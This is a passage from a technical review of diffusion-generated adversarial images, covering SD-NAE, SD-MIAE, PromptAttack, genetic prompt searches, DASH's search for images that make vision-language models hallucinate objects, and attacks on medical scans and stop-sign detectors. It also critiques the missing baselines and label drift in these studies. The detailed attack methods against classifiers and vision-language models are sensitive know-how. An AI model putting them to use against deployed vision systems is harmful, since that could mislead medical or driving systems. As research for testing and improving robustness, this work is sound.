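However, the bound applies only to the loose rate, and only if the labels are right. As a measure of how often the method finds a broccoli picture that the classifier gets wrong, 43.5% is only an estimate. Lenient labeling would make it too high, and overly strict labeling would make it too low. It also doesn't bound the rate for other classes, because the ten classes were hand-picked as the easiest to judge out of 25 that the classifier already handled well.

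### Twenty fresh pictures as a comparison

A success rate over 20 pictures is hard to interpret without knowing what 20 pictures would yield with no search at all. The following calculation is not from Lin and colleagues. If the classifier is right about an ordinary generated picture with probability a, and 20 pictures come from 20 independent arrays of noise, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − a²⁰

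At 90% accuracy, the minimum Lin and colleagues required of a class, this comes to 88%. It falls to 46% at 97% accuracy and 18% at 99%. An accuracy of 97.2% would reproduce the 43.5% almost exactly.

No figure is available for the classifier's real accuracy on the ten chosen classes. The closest comes from Haque and colleagues, who used the same kind of generator and classifier, the same 90% rule, and three of the same classes (forklift, fountain and hamster). Their classifier was right 96% of the time. At that accuracy, 56% of runs of 20 fresh pictures would include at least one error, a higher success rate than the gradient search achieved.

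This doesn't show that the search is worthless, and there are several reasons to expect the true baseline to be lower:

- Some of the 4% will be bad drawings by the generator, which the label check would throw out. If half of them are, the figure falls from 56% to 33%.
- Accuracy varies between classes, and errors concentrated in a few classes spoil fewer runs. With three quarters of the runs at 99% and a quarter at 91%, the average is still 97%, but the chance of an error falls from 46% to 35%.
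- Equal numbers of pictures may be the wrong basis for comparison. Haque and colleagues report 2 seconds for an ordinary picture and 17 for an SD-NAE one. In 17 seconds a tester could draw eight pictures, which at 96% accuracy include an error 28% of the time.

The calculation shows that a rate in the forties, with 20 tries per run, is not by itself evidence that the gradient contributed anything. A proper baseline would require drawing 20 fresh pictures per run and having the same people label the misclassified ones under the same rule. Subtracting the baseline rate from the reported rate would give the gradient's contribution.

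Even then, a tester would learn somewhat different things from the two procedures. With fresh noise, everything in the picture changes at once, and a failure shows that a misclassified picture exists. With fixed noise, the 20 pictures are versions of one scene that the classifier got right at the start, so the tester can compare the last version it classified correctly with the first it got wrong to see what changed. The versions are also far from independent, and 20 of them might produce fewer chance errors than 20 unrelated pictures.

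The closest control for SD-NAE would therefore keep the same noise and move the "cat" embedding the same distance in random directions. Lin and colleagues made such pictures to check that small moves preserve the subject. Measuring the classifier's error rate on many of them would separate the effect of the computed direction from the effect of moving away from the original word.

### SD-MIAE and the return to pixels

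Haque and colleagues call their own attack SD-MIAE. It starts with the SD-NAE search, written with a cosine-similarity term in place of the general distance penalty, and adds a "momentum-based" refinement. The name suggests a better way of moving through the space of embeddings, but the equations act on the finished picture:

m_(t+1) = μ · m_t + ∇ₓℓ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(m_(t+1))

The momentum m accumulates the gradients of earlier iterations, μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and α is the step size. With μ = 0 this is the fast gradient sign method in small steps. After each step the program pulls every pixel back to within ε of its value in the generated picture. Haque and colleagues chose ε = 0.2 and μ = 1.0 after trying a range of settings. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a pixel may change by 51 of 255 brightness levels, which is a lot for a perturbation that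 people are not supposed to notice.

They ran 100 optimizations against a ResNet-50, ten for each of ten classes. The classifier got 4% of ordinary pictures wrong, 44% of those made with SD-NAE and 79% of those made with SD-MIAE. The 4% seems to conflict with their statement that the classifier got every starting picture right, and probably reflects its 96% accuracy on the ten classes. The 44% is evidence that another group could get SD-NAE to work about as well as its inventors did, on mostly different classes.

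The additional 35 points come from the pixel refinement. When Haque and colleagues switched it off by setting ε to zero, the rate fell back to 44%. With ε at 0.03, adding momentum raised the rate from 44% to 62%, and with ε at 1.0 and full momentum it reached 100%. A pixel attack on the original starting pictures, with the same ε, would show whether the embedding search contributes anything to the 79%. The finished pictures are no longer natural adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they contain a perturbation computed pixel by pixel.

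However, the refinement may help to preserve the label. In the published algorithm it runs after every embedding step, so the prediction can flip while the embedding is still close to the original word. In the comparison pictures, SD-MIAE's hamster is still a hamster where SD-NAE produced a human. One would expect this if SD-MIAE relies mostly on the bounded pixel change, which usually can't alter the subject the way a change to the text embedding can.

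Haque and colleagues say they first counted all misclassified pictures, then checked by hand that each still resembled its class. It's unclear how strict they were, because the 100% at ε = 1.0 means either that every picture passed the check at a setting where they saw noticeable artifacts, or that they skipped the check for that series. They also report that a third of SD-NAE's wrong predictions had a confidence above 90%, mainly on pictures that were "highly distorted and unrecognizable". A third of 44 is not a whole number, so this figure may cover a different set of pictures from the headline rate. It still suggests that the most confident errors in an embedding attack are the least trustworthy.

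Haque and colleagues' clearest evidence of drift comes from targeted attacks. The target for each class was the class with the next lower number in ImageNet's list, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave that label while the picture kept its original class. SD-NAE, which searches the embedding alone, succeeded in 0% of cases, and SD-MIAE in 7%. Haque and colleagues explain that forcing a particular answer pushes the class embedding so far that the picture no longer shows its original subject.

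### Fixing the label by other means

SD-NAE changes the very word that should fix the label. One way out is to let something else fix it. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, wanted difficult pictures for training a classifier, and they left the class out of the search. They invented several placeholder words, gave them adjustable embeddings w, and solved

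minimize over w: average of −L(f(x), y), with x drawn from g(y, w)

The average is over many labels y and pictures x, whereas SD-NAE searches for one picture at a time. The generator g receives the label separately. For wildlife photographs, it keeps the area inside the animal's outline from a real image and generates only the surroundings. For a depth-estimation task, it receives a depth map that the new picture must follow.

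Drift can still occur, although this should prevent it. Yeo and colleagues warn that the search may fool the generator's label control instead of the classifier, which they call alignment collapse. In the depth task, the generator stopped following the depth map. In the wildlife task, an elephant appeared next to the giraffe, so a classifier that outputs "elephant" is not making much of an error. Another attack, SAGE, optimizes a similar variable to expose this kind of failure in the generator.

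Yeo and colleagues tried three remedies. They stopped the search once the loss reached a set threshold, because the loss has no minimum. They started generation from a noised version of the original image instead of from pure noise, so that less could change. For the wildlife pictures, they also changed the loss to maximize the classifier's uncertainty instead of pushing it away from "giraffe". This removes the reward for adding a clear elephant. However, the search now favors pictures that leave the classifier undecided, and people may well be undecided about them too.

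Unwanted objects like the elephant can also appear when a method doesn't optimize embeddings. *NatADiff* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and steers the denoising steps towards the boundary between the intended class and an adversarial one. It uses a conservative guidance setting because stronger guidance occasionally made the adversarial class appear in the image. *VENOM* (2025) also steers the sampling steps, with momentum and an adaptive control meant to keep the process stable. If adding the wrong object improves the loss, some searches will add it, whichever variable they optimize.

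### Vision-language models

An alternative is to add a second model's judgment to the loss. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) does this for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. It searches for pictures that make a model answer "Yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard. The search fails if the object appears, which is the opposite of the drift in SD-NAE.

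Their method, DASH-OPT, starts from 50 prompts for each object, written by a language model that had instructions to avoid the object itself. The text encoder processes each prompt, and the search then adjusts the conditioning C that goes into the image generator:

minimize over C: −log p_vlm("Yes" | q(C), question) − log(1 − p_det(object | q(C)))

q(C) is the generated picture, p_vlm the model's probability of answering "Yes", and p_det the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is present. A picture with a real leopard in it does well on the first term and badly on the second. The generator needs only one denoising step, which removes most of the computing cost that burdens SD-NAE.

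*DiG-IN* (2023), which this work builds on, adjusted more inputs, optimizing the initial noise together with a separate conditioning and a separate blank text for each denoising step. Augustin and colleagues describe one use as finding pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. Adjusting more inputs makes it easier to reach a failure, but ties the picture less closely to any readable description.

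DASH also includes a comparison close to the baseline missing from SD-NAE, because Augustin and colleagues used the same starting prompts with and without the gradient search. For each of 380 objects, they searched a huge web collection for images similar to either the 50 prompts or the 50 optimized pictures, and kept those for which the model answered "Yes" and the detector found nothing. For Google's PaliGemma model, the prompts led to 99,300 images and the optimized pictures to 221,700. For two versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT, the optimized pictures led to 1.6 and 1.7 times as many images as the prompts.

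So the gradient seems to help here, though part of the gain may come from searching for images with a picture instead of a sentence. The optimized pictures also found images further from the language model's suggestions. For "dam", the model's own prompts found waterfalls and stretches of water, while the optimized pictures also found sunsets, leaves and comic frogs.

The detector makes the procedure automatic, but like any auxiliary classifier, it can be wrong. If it misses a leopard that is in the picture, the procedure counts a correct "Yes" as a hallucination. Augustin and colleagues guarded against this with a very low threshold, discarding a picture if the detector gave the object even a small score. This also discards some real hallucinations, where the detector wrongly finds the object too, but it is probably the right choice.

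### Medical scans

*Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the text encoder itself to attack classifiers that sort breast ultrasound scans into categories such as benign and malignant. The attack encodes a real scan as a latent, adds a little noise, and uses Stable Diffusion to estimate the clean latent in a single step, with a prompt such as "ultrasound image of benign tumor in breast". The diffusion network stays frozen while gradient updates change the text encoder over 500 iterations, each with fresh noise. The program keeps the result closest to the original scan.

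Success rates ranged from 74% to 98% across three datasets and three classifiers, counting only scans that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack. The altered scans were also close to the originals, with LPIPS distances between 0.08 and 0.15, where 0 means no measured difference. Reducing the maximum amount of noise from 50 steps to 20 lowered the success rate for one classifier from 97% to 83%.

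The closeness comes partly from the setup. Medghalchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of prompt made little difference at such low noise levels, because most of the picture is already there. The text can then alter edges and texture but can hardly turn one organ into another. This reduces the risk of drift but also makes the attack more like a learned pixel perturbation than a change of description. A control would pass each scan through the same 500 rounds of noising and denoising with the original text encoder, to measure how often reconstruction alone changes the prediction.

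A small visual change, such as a slightly smoother tumour edge, may barely affect the LPIPS score but still matter to a radiologist making a diagnosis. Medghalchi and colleagues use LPIPS and two other automatic measures to argue that their images are clinically realistic, but none of these can confirm that a malignant tumour still looks malignant.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, filled that gap. Their attack resembles Medghalchi and colleagues', with a learned placeholder word in the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology" and a trainable text encoder. They measured its effect by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUROCs of three classifiers fell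 from 0.79, 0.76 and 0.68 to 0.39, 0.56 and 0.40. In a task with 15 labels, their AUROCs fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

A clinician then compared readings before and after the attack. The diagnosis was unchanged for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, which is good evidence that the classifier was at fault for those failures. With many diseases, it was unchanged for only 73.8%. In roughly a quarter of those images, the attack changed the picture enough to alter the diagnosis, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. The AUROC calculation still counts the original label as correct for all of them, so it overstates the classifiers' errors by an unknown amount. Pal and colleagues call this clinical check initial and want several radiologists and a measure of their agreement.

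The images had scored well on every automatic measure. Of the four attacks that Pal and colleagues compared, this one had the lowest average LPIPS distance across both tasks, at 0.167, and the highest average structural similarity to the originals.

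## Experiments that search for readable prompts

A tester can give a readable prompt, such as "orange minivan in front of a snowy forest", to another generator and test the resulting images on another classifier. Each new noise sample gives a new image of the same scene, so the tester can also measure how often a classifier mislabels images made from that prompt.

However, a gradient search can't move between words in small steps, and there are practical obstacles too. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that the internals of commercial generators such as Midjourney aren't public and that some of these generators limit queries. They give the price of a DALL-E 3 picture as $0.12. Their prompts have seven slots, and the slot for weather has eight options. If every slot had eight, there would be 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, prompts for each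 animal, and making eight pictures from each prompt would cost about $2 million. The scores are also noisy. A prompt with a true error rate of 50% produces two to six errors in eight pictures about 93% of the time, so a prompt can easily outscore a better one by chance.

### Covering the combinations

One answer is to test a well-spread sample of prompts. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, do this with a procedure called PromptAttack. They look for subgroups of a class on which a classifier does worse than it has to:

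R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

Here R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss on subgroup z. R_B(z) is the loss that even an ideal classifier would have, because some pictures are ambiguous. Nobody knows R_B for generated pictures, so Metzen and colleagues choose subgroups in which the class should be clear and treat R_B as zero.

In their main experiment, Metzen and colleagues looked for images of minivans that ImageNet classifiers misclassify. Viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background give 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, enough to include every combination of values for any three attributes at least once, and generated 16 images for each with Stable Diffusion. They ranked the prompts by the median score of their images, which a few badly drawn ones can't shift much.

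The classifiers recognized the minivan with high confidence when the prompt was neutral. But when the prompt asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the pictures "snowplow". ViT-B/16, another network, did the same for 300 of 1,000 pictures, although changing only one attribute didn't mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange more often than minivans are and appear in snow more often, and that a rear view hides the fact that there is no plow.

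ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, made this mistake on only 1% of the same pictures. Metzen and colleagues take that as indirect evidence that the pictures do show minivans. The argument is good, because if a quarter of the pictures had shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B would have had to misclassify nearly all of those. However, the gap between the networks may not hold for photographs. Of 16 web photographs that matched the prompt, VGG16 classified 8 as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B classified 6, far more than a 1% error rate would produce.

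The argument only helps when some classifier labels the pictures correctly. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that if most pictures for a prompt don't show the class, PromptAttack will report an error that the classifier didn't make. They also acknowledge that this can't be reliably detected unless a person checks the pictures. To reduce the risk, they gave the word "minivan" 1.5 times its normal weight in the prompt.

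In a separate test, the researchers sabotaged a car-or-truck classifier so that it failed on one known combination of colour, background and car type, then checked how high PromptAttack ranked that combination. PromptAttack did much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two later versions, apparently because version 1.5 followed the prompts more closely. The researchers also applied the method to pictures of people. For some demographic groups, such as old African men with long hair, one network labelled up to 25% of the pictures "ape".

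### Breeding prompts from the successful ones

Zhu and colleagues don't try to cover the combinations evenly. They use a genetic algorithm, which spends more of its queries on variations of prompts that already work. Their template has slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. The animal's name stays fixed, and the rest of the template asks for the animal to face forward and occupy the main part of the scene. Each prompt p receives a fitness score:

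fitness(p) = ASR(p) + λ · SEM(p), with λ = 0.1

ASR(p), the attack success rate, is the share of the prompt's pictures that the classifier identifies as something other than the animal in the prompt. It is calculated without checking the human label. SEM(p) is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors, which are similar when the image and text match.

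The search starts with 20 prompts filled with random words and repeats the following steps for up to eight generations:

1. Generate pictures for each prompt, query the classifier and compute the fitness.
2. Draw pairs of parents, with a probability proportional to fitness.
3. Build each child by taking the word in every slot from one parent or the other (crossover).
4. Replace each word, with a probability of 1%, by another word for the same slot (mutation).
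5. Draw the prompts that survive, again in proportion to fitness.
6. Take the prompt with the lowest fitness, pick two of its words at random and remove them from the vocabulary.

The table shows one generation with four invented prompts for a cat. The prompts differ in three slots, and the classifier has labeled eight images generated from each.

| Prompt | Colour, gesture, weather | Errors in 8 | CLIP similarity | Fitness | Chance per draw |
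|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | green, stretching, foggy | 6 | 0.24 | 0.774 | 48% |
| B | white, sitting, sunny | 0 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 2% |
| C | grey, jumping, humid | 4 | 0.26 | 0.526 | 33% |
| D | orange, sleeping, snowy | 2 | 0.28 | 0.278 | 17% |

A and C are the most likely parents. Their child might take "green" and "foggy" from A and "jumping" from C. With seven slots, mutation has about a 7% chance of changing at least one of the child's words. B has the lowest fitness, so the program might remove "white" and "sunny" from the vocabulary, and mutation could then no longer reintroduce them. The program chooses which words to remove at random, so either word may have had nothing to do with B's low fitness. Still, removing words cut the number of queries needed to reach a 70% success rate from 201 to 127.

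Zhu and colleagues attacked two versions of ResNet-101, a standard image classifier. One was trained on ImageNet, and they fine-tuned the other on Animals-10, a dataset of about 28,000 photographs of ten animals, until it was more than 98% accurate on that dataset. They used Midjourney to generate 160 images per animal for each kind of prompt.

| Source of the prompts | Error rate, ImageNet version | Error rate, Animals-10 version |
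|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the animal | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words in the template | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Genetic search | 84.7% | 85.7% |

The SD-NAE experiment has no baseline like these random prompts, which show that the template and its vocabulary alone raise the error rate from 1% to 29%. The search adds another 56 percentage points. Combinatorial testing scores only slightly higher than random words in this comparison, but it is meant to cover the combinations evenly, so its low average is not a flaw.

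### How many of the errors belong to the classifier

Zhu and colleagues found the clearest sign of drift when they ran the search with and without the CLIP term. They took 50 misclassified pictures from each version and asked ten volunteers to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each picture showed the intended animal. The average rating was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it. So without the term, many pictures counted as successes can barely have shown the animal, even though every prompt named it.

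The term's large effect is hard to explain, because its contribution to the fitness is small. Raising the similarity from 0 to 1 would add 0.1, while one more misclassified picture in eight adds 0.125. Raising prompt A's similarity from 0.24 to 0.34 in the example above would lift its fitness only from 0.774 to 0.784. If the program multiplied similarities by 100, as people often do when they report CLIP scores, the term would outweigh misclassification, but the published formula has no such factor. We also can't tell from the average of 8.1 how many pictures people would label differently, since the volunteers rated the presence of a given animal and didn't have to name what they saw.

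Zhu and colleagues don't estimate how many of the random-prompt pictures drifted, but their results for each animal allow a rough estimate. Random words misled the ImageNet version on 3.0% of the chicken pictures and the Animals-10 version on 46.8%. On the dog pictures, they misled the ImageNet version 76.5% of the time and the Animals-10 version 12.7%. If the chicken pictures had stopped showing chickens, the ImageNet version should have failed on them too. Averaging the lower of the two rates for each of the ten animals gives about 21%, a rough ceiling on the share of random-word pictures that drifted. At least some of the 36.5% and the 29.3% must then be real classifier errors.

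This estimate assumes that the two versions were given similar pictures and rarely gave a drifted picture its intended label by chance. It can't be extended to the genetic search, which rewards drift because it rewards misclassification.

### Green, foggy, humid and stretching

Zhu and colleagues examined 198 misclassified pictures from the most successful prompts to find out which words cause errors. "Green" appeared in the prompts for 61.0% of them, "stretching" for 53.3%, "two" for 50.5%, "foggy" for 46.3%, "wearing clothes" for 38.1%, and "humid" and "wearing a pair of glasses" for 35.5% each.

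These frequencies are weak evidence on their own. At eight pictures per prompt, 198 pictures would come from fewer than 30 prompts, and prompts with the same ancestors inherit some of the same words. A harmless word can therefore spread because it appeared beside an effective one. Zhu and colleagues got more convincing evidence by putting the frequent words into 12 new prompts, such as one for a dog wearing clothes on a foggy day. The classifier got 72.9% of the 48 pictures wrong, compared with 29.3% for random words. It also made more errors on photographs that they found with the same words. Because the new prompts combined several of the words, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

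The words also differ in what they reveal about the classifier. A stretching cat has an unusual outline, but people recognize it easily, so the classifier is probably at fault if it makes an error. A green dog is just as easy to recognize but doesn't occur in nature, so it falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of a natural adversarial example. "Humid" has no definite appearance. Midjourney drew something in response to the word that misled the classifier, perhaps haze or water drops, and a tester has to look at the pictures to find out what it was.

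Fog could mislead a classifier about an animal that people see clearly, or it could hide the animal from people too. Thick fog makes R_B, in Metzen and colleagues' notation, greater than zero, so some of the loss is unavoidable. The template specifies a large animal facing forward, which should help keep it visible if the generator follows the prompt. But the success rates don't distinguish between the two possibilities, and neither does the volunteers' average, which covers all the words together.

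A direct test would be to generate pictures from the same prompts with and without "foggy" and ask people to name the animal, with "can't tell" as an option. If fog reduced people's accuracy from 99% to 97% and the classifier's from 99% to 60%, the failures would be due to the classifier. If people's accuracy fell to 65% instead, most of the failures would be due to poor visibility.

### Other generators and other classifiers

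Because the result is text, Zhu and colleagues could give the same prompts to other generators. Prompts optimized on Midjourney had a success rate of 93% there and 63% to 90% on six other generators. Prompts optimized on Stable Diffusion had a success rate of 73% there and 53% to 80% elsewhere. So the effect isn't specific to one generator. DALL-E 3 had the lowest rate both times. It may follow prompts more faithfully, in which case some of the higher rates elsewhere would come from images that drifted from the prompt, but this is only a guess.

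The finished pictures also transferred to other classifiers. Those made against ResNet misled it 97% of the time and misled eleven other networks 86% to 92% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't depend entirely on a classifier's architecture, and that adversarial training, which usually prepares a network for pixel noise, may not protect against it.

Drift would produce the same pattern, though, since every competent classifier should reject a picture that no longer shows a cat. The error rates are also surprisingly similar across networks. AlexNet, from 2012, got 86% of the pictures wrong, while ConvNeXt-L, a much newer network with adversarial training, got 91% wrong. If the pictures were clear and the classifiers at fault, we would expect the better network to make fewer errors. Pictures made against ConvNeXt-L misled it 77% of the time but misled ViT 88% of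 the time. We can't tell from transfer rates alone whether the networks share a weakness or the pictures are hard for anybody.

Zhu and colleagues also used the words from the animal prompts in prompts about people. When the prompts described people wearing clothes and stretching in fog, a race classifier's output differed from the race in the prompt for 53.3% of the pictures, compared with 25.0% for random words. This is weaker evidence of classifier error than the animal results, because a generated face has no race apart from the one in the prompt, and observers may disagree about which race it appears to be.

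Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) later repeated the search in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* with an open generator, Z-Image. They used the same population size and number of generations and again reached success rates above 84%. They then used 1,000 of the pictures to test models that match images with text. CLIP chose the animal in the prompt, which counted as the correct answer, for only 38.25% of them. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind, did better on nearly all of their test sets.

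CLIP similarity was supposed to ensure that the pictures still showed the animal, but CLIP labels most of them as something else. This is a problem for the method, because either the pictures no longer show the animal or CLIP is an unreliable test of whether they do.

### Prompts that remove the object's features

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) deliberately aim for drift, which was a flaw in the attacks described so far. They ask a generator for a stop sign without the features that make one recognizable, then test whether object detectors, which locate and name objects, still report a stop sign. The attack succeeds when it produces unnoticed drift (h ≠ y, f = y), which a raw count misses.

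Sato and colleagues changed four features with fixed phrases, without an iterative search, so that a stop sign became square, turned blue, read "hello" or had a checkerboard pattern. They made 50 pictures for each combination with each of three generators and tested five detectors. They also asked 82 people whether the object was in the picture. The table gives the stop-sign results for DeepFloyd IF, the generator with the highest detection rates.

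| Change to the stop sign | Average detection rate | People who answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 32% | 8% |

Sato and colleagues emphasize that with the altered text, detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of the pictures, while 93% of people did not see one. The human figures need careful interpretation. Only 65% of people answered "yes" to photographs of real stop signs, so some "no" answers can't be due to any attack. The questionnaire was titled "AI Images' Realism Survey", which may have led some people to judge whether the sign looked genuine. But the fall in "yes" answers from 56% for an unaltered generated sign to 7% for the altered text is much too large for this to explain.

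The two columns also cover different sets of pictures. The detection rate covers all 50 pictures for a prompt, while people saw only three of them, each of which had already fooled at least one detector. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed the human label for the whole collection. The relevant figure is the share of pictures that a detector classifies as a stop sign but most people don't, and measuring it requires both judgments on the same pictures.

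The right answer is also debatable. A red octagon that reads "hello" isn't a valid stop sign, but "stop sign" is a reasonable name for its shape and colour. For the other objects, people's answers depended on which feature changed. For fire hydrants, 48% of people still answered "yes" when the pattern changed and 31% when the colour changed, but only 1% when the shape changed.

Image classifiers gave similar results. In the supplement, Sato and colleagues report that, with all four features changed, four classifiers on average still labeled 47% to 78% of the pictures "stop sign", depending on the generator. These classifiers must choose a COCO category, and COCO has no other road signs, so "stop sign" may be the closest available answer. A detector's mistakes are more informative because it can also report no object.

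Sato and colleagues attribute the effect to non-robust features, patterns that help a network predict the class but that people don't notice. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images processed to suppress such patterns. Both recognized 93% of the unaltered generated signs. With all four features changed, the ordinary classifier still labeled 78% of the images as stop signs, and the other labeled 61%. So hidden patterns may explain part of the effect, but most of it remained after training meant to reduce reliance on them. Remaining visible cues, such as a post or a roadside setting, could explain much of the rest. Testing hand-drawn blue square signs would help separate the two explanations, because the drawings would have the visible features without the generator's hidden ones.

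Finally, they printed 11 pictures and held them in front of a Tesla Model 3, whose display showed a stop sign for 8 of them (73%). They had chosen pictures that scored highly with other detectors, so this rate doesn't apply to such pictures in general. The effect was also less reliable at different distances. Two of the eight came from Google's Duet generator with the plain prompt "stop sign". According to Sato and colleagues, these two didn't look like stop signs, so the generator had removed the features without being told to. Because the attack was hard to deploy in practice, another group built a successor, *MAGIC* (2024), in which several language models work together.

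### Language models that propose the prompts

A template limits the search to words somebody thought of in advance. A language model can write new descriptions and revise them based on the classifier's scores for the pictures. Two recent systems work this way, but neither searches directly for errors.

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, want to find out what a classifier has learned to associate with one of its outputs, using only the probabilities it returns. For output j, the system tries to solve

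maximize over p: φ(G(p))_j

where p is the prompt, G the generator and φ(·)_j the classifier's probability for class j. The search doesn't receive the name of the class and starts from "a picture of a random object". After each picture, the program compares the new score s_t with a running average of earlier scores:

T_t = s_t − s̄_(t−1)

The program turns the result into a short verbal report that the score is rising, falling or flat. The report also recommends a small or a large change, depending on the distance to a set threshold. One language model reads the report and suggests an edit, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The program also keeps a record of the best prompts and tests their words one at a time. A run can last 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or just over four hours, but it stops early if ten pictures in a row receive the target label.

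Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the resulting words were to the true class names for 30 ImageNet classes. The average similarity was 0.64 for a ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a ViT, against 0.03 for random words. This is a good result for a system that explains classifiers, but it also shows why an image that strongly activates a class isn't necessarily misclassified. The easiest way to get a high score for "broccoli" is usually to draw broccoli, which the classifier then labels correctly.

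The system can help find errors when it turns up something that shouldn't matter. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often gives away the type of bird, it found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues also note that the "dog sled" class might respond to huskies, snow or people in winter clothing. If a picture made from "snow" alone gets the label "dog sled", and a person confirms that it contains no sled, the tester has found an error.

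*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) builds more of that check into the system. Its agent, based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes an attribute that a vision model may rely on, then generates and edits pictures to test the idea. When the agent reaches a conclusion, another instance of the language model writes two sets of prompts for the object, one with the attribute and one without. If the average scores for the two sets are too close, the agent revises its explanation and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

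The agent looks for a description that separates high scores from low ones, whereas UNBOX looks only for high scores. To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known faults, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the bird isn't on a beach. The agent identified the faults better than versions without the self-check, and its explanations generally improved from round to round.

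The comparison is closer to a search for errors, because a low score for a picture that contains the object may mean that the model missed it. But a lower score can still be high enough for a correct prediction, and the generator may not have drawn what the prompt asked for. Whether a miss is an error also depends on how a person would label the picture, as two of Li and colleagues' findings show. They report that YOLOv8, a detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk is still a pedestrian, so missing one is an error. They also report that CLIP recognizes teachers by their classrooms. People do much the same and may have no reason to call someone pictured in a park a teacher, so CLIP's failure to do so may not be an error.

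## Experiments that edit real photographs by instruction

When a search starts from a photograph, people have already labelled what it shows. The tester can also make the same edit without the attack, which gives three accuracy figures for a classifier: on the original photographs, after a plain edit and after an adversarial one. The total loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

A_original − A_attacked = (A_original − A_plain) + (A_plain − A_attacked)

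If the instruction is "make it in snow", the first bracket measures the effect of the snow and any damage the editor does. The second measures what the attack adds. Either can include drift, because the label describes the original photograph and the edited version may show something else.

### A fixed instruction and 8,192 weights

In Instruct2Attack, by Liu and colleagues, a person or the language model GPT-4 writes the instruction beforehand. The search changes only how strongly the photograph and the instruction steer each part of the picture, though it is easy to mistake for a search over instructions because of the attack's name and because Liu and colleagues describe it as language-guided.

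The editor is InstructPix2Pix, with its network weights frozen. Its sampler combines three noise predictions, using an image weight s_I of 1.5 and a text weight s_T of 7.5. Liu and colleagues multiply these by two arrays, α and β:

ε̃ = ε(z_t, ∅, ∅) + s_I · α ⊙ [ε(z_t, c_I, ∅) − ε(z_t, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · β ⊙ [ε(z_t, c_I, c_T) − ε(z_t, c_I, ∅)]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each array has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 entries between 0 and 1, and the same arrays apply at all 20 denoising steps. Setting every entry to 1 gives the plain edit, so the search can only weaken the guidance. Lowering an entry of α to 0.2 reduces the image weight there from 1.5 to 0.3. If β stays at 1, the text weight at that entry is then 25 times the image weight instead of 5 times, which strengthens the instruction relative to the photograph.

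The search tries to

maximize over α, β: L(F(x_adv), y) − λ · max(0, d(x_adv, x) − 0.3)

Here L is the cross-entropy, −log p(y), which grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the photograph's label y. The distance d is the LPIPS distance between the edited picture x_adv and the original x. The penalty is zero up to the limit of 0.3 and rises steeply beyond it, because λ is 100. A distance of 0.32 adds a penalty of 2, which cancels the gain from lowering the classifier's confidence in the right class from 50% to about 7%. Liu and colleagues found that 28.8% of the pictures exceeded the limit when λ was 10, and none did when it was 100.

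An attack on one photograph runs as follows:

1. The program draws the initial noise once and sets every entry of α and β to 1.
2. InstructPix2Pix edits the photograph, and the program computes the loss from the result.
3. The program traces the gradient back through the classifier, the decoder and the denoising steps to the two arrays.
4. It moves every entry by 0.1 in the direction that raises the objective, then cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1.
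5. It stops when the classifier is wrong and the picture is within the LPIPS limit, or after 200 rounds.

If J is the objective, the update for α is

α ← clip(α + 0.1 · sign(∇_α J), 0, 1)

and the update for β has the same form. An entry can go from 1 to 0 in ten rounds, so the search has time to switch off the guidance wherever that helps. Stopping at the first success tends to leave the picture near the classifier's decision boundary, where ambiguous pictures are more common.

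A final projection enforces the limit. It holds α and β fixed, sets the text weight s_T to zero and raises the image weight s_I in steps of 0.2, up to 10, until the picture is close enough to the photograph. It then uses bisection to find the largest s_T, up to 20, that keeps the picture within the limit. Because the projection puts closeness to the photograph first, a picture that needs much correction may end up with little of the snow specified in the instruction.

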